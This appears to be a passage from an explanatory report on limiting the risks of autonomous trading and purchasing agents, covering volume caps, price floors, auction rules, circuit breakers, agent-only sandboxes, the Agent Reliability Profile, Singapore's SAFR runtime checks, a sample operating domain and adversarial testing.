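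A developer can add a fixed maximum to keep rising volume from loosening a limit. The fund's program, for example, could have capped its sales each minute at 9% of the previous minute's volume or 1,000 contracts, whichever was lower. In the model with ten resales, the sale would then take about 75 minutes instead of 13.

But selling 1,000 contracts would still have used up almost all the buy orders waiting at the worst moment of the crash. The developer could also limit sales to 5% of the waiting buy orders, which would have allowed only about 52 contracts at that point. With both limits in place, market data could only lower sales below the fixed maximum of 1,000 a minute. A spoofer who posted false buy orders could not push sales above that maximum, though a rival who withdrew real ones could slow the program down. Slower selling would also leave the fund exposed to a falling market for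 longer.

A price floor would limit the damage differently. The E-Mini fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, so a rule against selling more than 2% below the 2:41 price would have stopped the program during those minutes. The fund would then have remained exposed to the risk that the unsold contracts were meant to offset, and other investors could still have sold.

Price limits can even make a short position more dangerous. If an agent that sold shares at $20 may never pay more than $25, it cannot buy them back at $30, and its loss keeps growing as the price rises to $60. The developer needs to treat trades that open a position differently from trades that close one.

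A limit shared across several accounts can control an effect that no single agent would cause. A developer can set one limit for all copies of its agent, and a broker can set one for all its own customers, but not for those of other brokers. An exchange could apply a limit to everyone, but agents that expected the limit to be reached would then have a reason to sell early.

Adding up orders would not reveal the two shops' high prices, because each shop sells fifty items whether it charges $7 or $10. A price ceiling of $8 would help more, reducing the extra that customers pay from $300 to $100 a week. But if the product's cost rose from $6 to $9, the shops would have to sell at a loss or stop selling. Whoever sets the ceiling must therefore keep track of costs, which are part of the market. The shops cannot simply agree on a ceiling, because competition law restricts price agreements between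 rivals.

*Institutional AI* proposes public rules that govern all the agents in a simulated market. Another approach is to change how agents learn. Hadfield and Koh report Abada and Lambin's finding that forcing agents to try more prices moves prices towards the competitive level. This could reduce the harm to customers without anyone having to know the right price, but a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to do it voluntarily.

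## Combining market rules, monitored conditions and action limits

Engineers design roads to prevent some accidents however badly people drive. A barrier down the middle of a motorway, for example, stops most head-on collisions. People also design markets, and a market's rules determine what an opponent can do to an agent. A developer can combine those rules with limits on the agent's own actions and with market conditions that the agent monitors.

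### Auctions that protect a bidder

In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders who know what an item is worth to them can do no better than bid that amount, whatever the others bid. For example, a purchasing agent should bid $100 for a machine part that is worth $100 to the agent's owner.

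| Highest rival bid | Agent bids $90 | Agent bids $100 | Agent bids $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | Gains $20 | Gains $20 | Gains $20 |
| $95 | Gains nothing | Gains $5 | Gains $5 |
| $120 | Gains nothing | Gains nothing | Loses $20 |

An agent that bids $100 can never lose money, so its operating domain needs no condition on how rivals bid, but it does require the auctioneer to follow the rules. A seller who saw the agent's bid could invent a rival bid of $99 and cut the agent's gain from $20 to $1, though the agent still would not lose money.

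This protection doesn't extend to shares, because their value depends on facts that other bidders may know. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $18 or $22. Two agents don't know which value is correct, so each bids $20. A third bidder knows the value and bids it. If the share is worth $22, the informed bidder wins and pays $20. If it is worth $18, one of the agents wins, pays the other's $20 bid and loses $2.

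Other rules reduce the advantage of speed. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news makes a posted price out of date, the trader who posted it races to cancel it while others race to trade at it. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied price gaps between two investments that both track the S&P 500 index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price.

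Suppose an agent is offering 1,000 shares at $20 when news raises their value to $21. The agent needs 2 milliseconds to cancel, and its fastest rival needs 1 millisecond to buy. On an ordinary exchange, the agent loses $1,000. With a batch auction every 100 milliseconds, the rival can beat the cancellation only if the news breaks between 2 milliseconds and 1 millisecond before an auction, which happens 1% of the time. Even then, several rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $21. Batch auctions don't help against someone with private information, because the agent doesn't know to cancel.

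Exchanges could also use batch auctions when ordinary trading breaks down. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes a 1992 proposal by the economist Ananth Madhavan to switch to periodic auctions instead of halting trade. These auctions can continue when dealers refuse to quote prices, so an agent that needed to sell would still have a way to sell.

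### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell

A circuit breaker is like a safe state for a whole market, and everyone knows its trigger in advance. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither rule applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

A circuit breaker may make the price fall faster as it nears the threshold for a halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors don't want to hold shares they can't sell during a halt, so they sell as the threshold approaches. Their sales lower the price and make the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. According to MIT Sloan, the team also examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to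 2020. As the market approached the threshold, trading increased, price swings grew and further falls became more likely.

China's experience suggests that a tight threshold is risky. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of stocks that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of these ceilings increased six-fold as the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

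Evidence from the four US halts of March 2020 suggests the opposite. The World Federation of Exchanges reports, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges run both the federation and the working group, so both have an interest in showing that the exchanges' safeguards work. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the market opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush during normal trading.

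Sifat and Mohamad call the wider evidence mixed. The magnet effect is hard to measure, partly because large falls tend to come with large price swings even where no threshold exists. The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain and probably depends on the threshold. Chen told MIT Sloan that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and monitor direct signs of disorderly trading as well as prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a volatility-based trigger reduced the side effects.

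An agent can lose more than 7% even when a 7% circuit breaker halts trading. On the first three halt days in March 2020, the index finished 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% below its previous close. An agent that has borrowed money also cannot sell shares to repay its lender during the halt, so its developer has to allow for a larger fall before the agent can act.

### Approved counterparties and closed markets

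A developer can also restrict who the agent deals with. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes agents that find and pay their own counterparties, and discusses "Know Your Agent" checks, which verify an agent's identity much as a bank verifies a customer's. Such checks make it easier to limit repeated losses, because an opponent cannot simply return under a new name.

Restricting an agent to approved suppliers reduces competition. If the cheapest approved supplier charges $10.40 for a part that an unapproved one sells for $10, an agent that buys 10,000 parts a year spends an extra $4,000. The restriction is worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than that. An approved supplier can also still raise its price once it learns that the agent always accepts. On a stock exchange, where orders are anonymous, a developer can usually choose the exchange but not the agent's trading partners.

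*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers separating whole markets of AI agents from the human economy. It calls such a market a sandbox, and the sandbox's permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. One way to reduce permeability is to give the agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

Suppose outsiders can move at most $50,000 a day in total into an agents-only market. If the market collapses after twenty days, outsiders lose at most $1 million, however much the agents have traded among themselves. This assumes that no outsider lends money against the agents' currency, because such loans could spread the losses.

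Closing the market completely would prevent agents from buying anything their owners could use, and Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless. Partial closure also causes problems. Under the $50,000 limit, a firm whose agent needed $80,000 of components would have to wait until the next day, even if nobody else was moving money in. A similar limit on withdrawals could make owners rush to take their money out at the first sign of trouble, as investors may do before a trading halt.

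A single developer also cannot decide how permeable the agent economy is. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property and expect a highly permeable economy to emerge unless people coordinate to prevent it. For now, a closed market is most useful to a developer as a place to test an agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some high-risk sectors may require such testing before deployment.

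### The Agent Reliability Profile

In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues proposed an assurance document for financial agents, the Agent Reliability Profile, which already combines an operating domain with action limits. They borrow the operating domain from driving but argue that "a single conditioning axis is insufficient", because agents can do far more than carry passengers between two points. The table shows the main parts of a Profile, with details from their example of an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime.

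| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, and who or what takes over when it cannot continue | An analyst approves every decision |
| Operational design domain | Use case, data, scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Alerts about certain suspicious patterns in retail accounts |
| Permitted and prohibited actions | What the agent may and may not do | May recommend a decision; may not close a case or freeze an account |
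| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | Read-only access to customer data and a record of its work |
| Validity period | How long the claim lasts | One month |
| Invalidation list | Changes that end the claim early | A new model, new tools, new types of alert or looser controls |

The autonomy tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software must bring it to a tested safe state. The firm's written policy does not determine the tier. Hsu and colleagues move an agent from T2 to T3 if it needs human approval but the logs show that people approve everything by reflex.

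A firm can describe its agent from its own documents (Level 1), test it (Level 2) or have an independent assessor test it (Level 3). The levels for the tier, domain, actions and controls may differ, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. A trading firm that tested its order limits thoroughly but never tested the agent's domain could therefore not rise above Level 1 overall.

For a trading agent, the main weakness is that the domain has no entry for who may trade against the agent, what they might do or how much of the market's volume the agent may take. Market impact appears only as a risk factor recorded beside the autonomy tier. Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses, including executing trades, and say that an agent should recognise when it has left its domain. Their example is a market research agent that refuses to handle margin calls, which involves a change of task, not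 a change in the market.

The invalidation list has the same gap. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's risk shifts as its environment evolves, but the changes they list concern the agent, its permissions, its controls or its use. In the earlier example, a market-making agent breaks even when 20% of its customers are better informed and loses $0.60 a share when 50% are. If the proportion rose to 50% the day after the firm issued a one-month Profile, an agent selling 1,000 shares a day could lose about $12,000 over twenty trading days without triggering anything on the list.

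The draft covers some of what opponents might do. Its test scenarios include hostile inputs and hidden instructions, and its suggested controls include caps on the value, volume and speed of transactions. Firms write the details of each domain themselves, so they could add market conditions and opponents without changing the rest of the Profile.

### Singapore's checks before execution

A Profile describes limits but doesn't enforce them. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with industry partners to publish a paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework for enforcing limits while an agent is running. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR covers agents that submit trading orders, make payments or approve credit, among other tasks.

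Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four components, which work in this order:

1. An identity check confirms that the agent is on the firm's register.
2. A controls repository supplies the rules that apply to the proposed action, including company policy, regulation and the customer's instructions.
3. A "disposition engine" denies the action, refers it to a person, carries it out automatically or lets it proceed under observation.
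4. An audit log records the decision in a form that reveals any later tampering.

Firms can install SAFR as a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests, much like the separate checking program described earlier. Alternatively, the agent can produce the required record itself before each action, but the firm must then make sure that the agent cannot act without one.

The market can change while an action waits for a person to review it. Suppose an agent proposes to sell 5,000 shares when the market has traded 100,000 in the past hour, so the order is 5% of hourly volume. When a reviewer approves it an hour later, hourly volume has fallen to 20,000 shares and the order is 25% of it. The program should therefore check the order again before releasing it. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for market agents, which revalidates the financial state before an action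 goes ahead.

SAFR and the Profile complement each other, since one enforces limits and the other lets outsiders see and test them. But SAFR is voluntary, whereas EU trading rules already require firms to set limits. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier voluntary AI frameworks in Singapore later shaped supervision. That is a forecast based on past practice, and MAS has not committed to it.

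### A sample domain

The hypothetical operating domain below is for an agent that sells shares a fund already owns. The company's shares closed at $20 yesterday, about 10 million of them trade each day, and their daily volatility is 2%.

| Part | Entry | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sell shares in one named company | Ask the agent to buy, or to sell something else |
| Market conditions | Exchange open; two price feeds agree within 0.1%; buy orders for at least 50,000 shares within 1% of the current price | Replay old data with added faults and time how long the agent takes to stop |
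| Share of volume | Each minute, at most 5% of the previous minute's volume and never more than 1,000 shares | Simulate traders who resell what they buy |
| Counterparties | Members of two named exchanges; no private offers or messages | Send outside offers and check that none reaches the agent |
| Action limits | At most 100,000 shares a day; limit orders at $19.40 or more; no borrowing or short selling | Send forbidden orders to the checking program |
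| Opponents' assumed powers | May know this whole table, trade any amount and post or withdraw orders; cannot alter the price feeds or the checking program | Pay outsiders to profit from the agent |
| Safe state | Cancel all orders, keep the unsold shares and alert a named trader | Stop the agent at random moments during a sale |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or earlier if the software, limits or exchange rules change, or if prices react more strongly than in testing | Make each change in a test copy and check that the agent loses permission to trade |

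The fund can now state a maximum loss on the shares the agent sells. None of them will sell for less than $19.40, so a day's sales can bring in at most $60,000 less than they would have at yesterday's close, before fees. This limit holds whatever opponents do, as long as the checking program works.

The market conditions make a loss of that size less likely, but an opponent can interfere with them. A rival could post buy orders for 50,000 shares to satisfy the condition, then withdraw them as soon as the agent started selling. The agent would then sell into a weak market, but still no more than 1,000 shares a minute and never below $19.40. Each condition that an opponent can fake therefore needs an action limit to contain the damage.

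### Testing with opponents who adapt

Some of these tests are straightforward because their results don't depend on how anyone responds to the agent. A developer can test the checking program with an order for 1,000 shares, which it should forward, and one for 1,001, which it should block. The developer also needs to send several orders at once and disconnect the price feeds, because some of the worst failures described earlier involved running totals or missing data.

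Testing the share of volume requires a simulated market that responds to the agent. The results depend on why prices fall in the simulation. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated traders with stop-loss orders and found that price limits and trading halts prevented falls about equally well when their settings matched. Halts did better with some other settings, but according to the study, this finding applies only to individual stocks and to falls caused by mistaken orders. A developer should therefore simulate more than one cause, such as a mistaken order, bad news and a rival who knows the agent's limits.

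The developer can then try selling small amounts in the real market. According to the square-root law, selling 10,000 shares a day should move the price by about 0.06%, and selling 100,000 by about 0.20%. If the smaller sales move the price much more than predicted, the developer should not increase them.

But a small trial may not attract serious opponents. Suppose a rival would have to spend $20,000 to work out how to earn 5 cents from each share the agent sells. If the agent sold 10,000 shares a day, the rival would need forty days to recover the cost and might not bother. At 100,000 shares a day, the rival would need only four. The agent could therefore pass a month's trial and meet its first determined opponent after the developer had raised its trading limit.

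To find such weaknesses earlier, the developer can give outsiders the full table and a copy of the agent, then pay them a share of what they win from it in a simulated market. The outsiders should be able to play many rounds and use what they learn. The developer can also train a program to exploit the agent. Both need to start again after each repair, because the repair may have created a new weakness.

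Suppose the best attack found in the test costs the fund $18,000 a day. The developer should still state a maximum loss of $60,000, because somebody may find a better attack. If an attack in the test cost more than $60,000 on the shares sold, that would mean the checking program was faulty.

Tracking total selling costs is a slow way to detect an opponent after deployment. If the agent sells evenly through the day, ordinary price movements typically shift its average sale price up or down by about 1.2%, while its own impact costs about 0.13%. If a rival raised that cost to 0.30%, it would take roughly nine months of trading to distinguish the increase from chance. Measuring how the price moves in the minute after each order would give the developer many more observations and less noise. The 30-day limit is still useful because it prompts a new test even if monitoring has found nothing.

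### When stopping is costly

Cancelling orders is quick, but it leaves the agent's owner with whatever position the agent had at the time. Suppose the agent has sold 60,000 shares when the price falls below $19.40 and the agent stops. If the price then falls to $18, the remaining 40,000 shares lose another $56,000 in value. This is more than $36,000, the most the fund could have lost under the price floor on the 60,000 shares it had sold. The fund may also have needed the money from the sale to pay its customers.

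Stopping can be worse when two trades are meant to offset each other. In March 2020 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its stock-index futures about a minute after each halt in the stock market. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, about 4,400 contracts traded in these gaps, and the exchange cancelled none of them. But options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. If an agent had bought options during one of the gaps and sold futures to offset their risk, its options trade could have been cancelled while its futures trade stood, and it would then have lost money if the market rose.

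Continuing to sell is not always safer, because rivals can profit from an agent they know must sell. As a compromise, the developer could let the agent close its position slowly, under a lower volume limit and a separate price floor, but forbid it to open a new one. The developer could also have the agent hand the position to a person. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the alert and gain competent control, what information the agent passes on and what it does in the meantime. If a trader needs ten minutes to understand the position, the safety claim has to cover that period.

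The Working Group recommended that important trading firms rehearse a market-wide halt at least once a year, including how their systems receive the halt message and send orders afterwards. An agent's developer should do the same while the agent holds open positions. Since October 2020, US stock-index futures have been set to resume five minutes before shares, so the rehearsal should include one market reopening before another.

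The developer also needs to limit the position to what its owner can afford to hold until trading resumes or a person takes over. For the borrowing trader in the earlier example, allowing for an overnight fall of 20% instead of 5% would cut the largest safe position by almost half.
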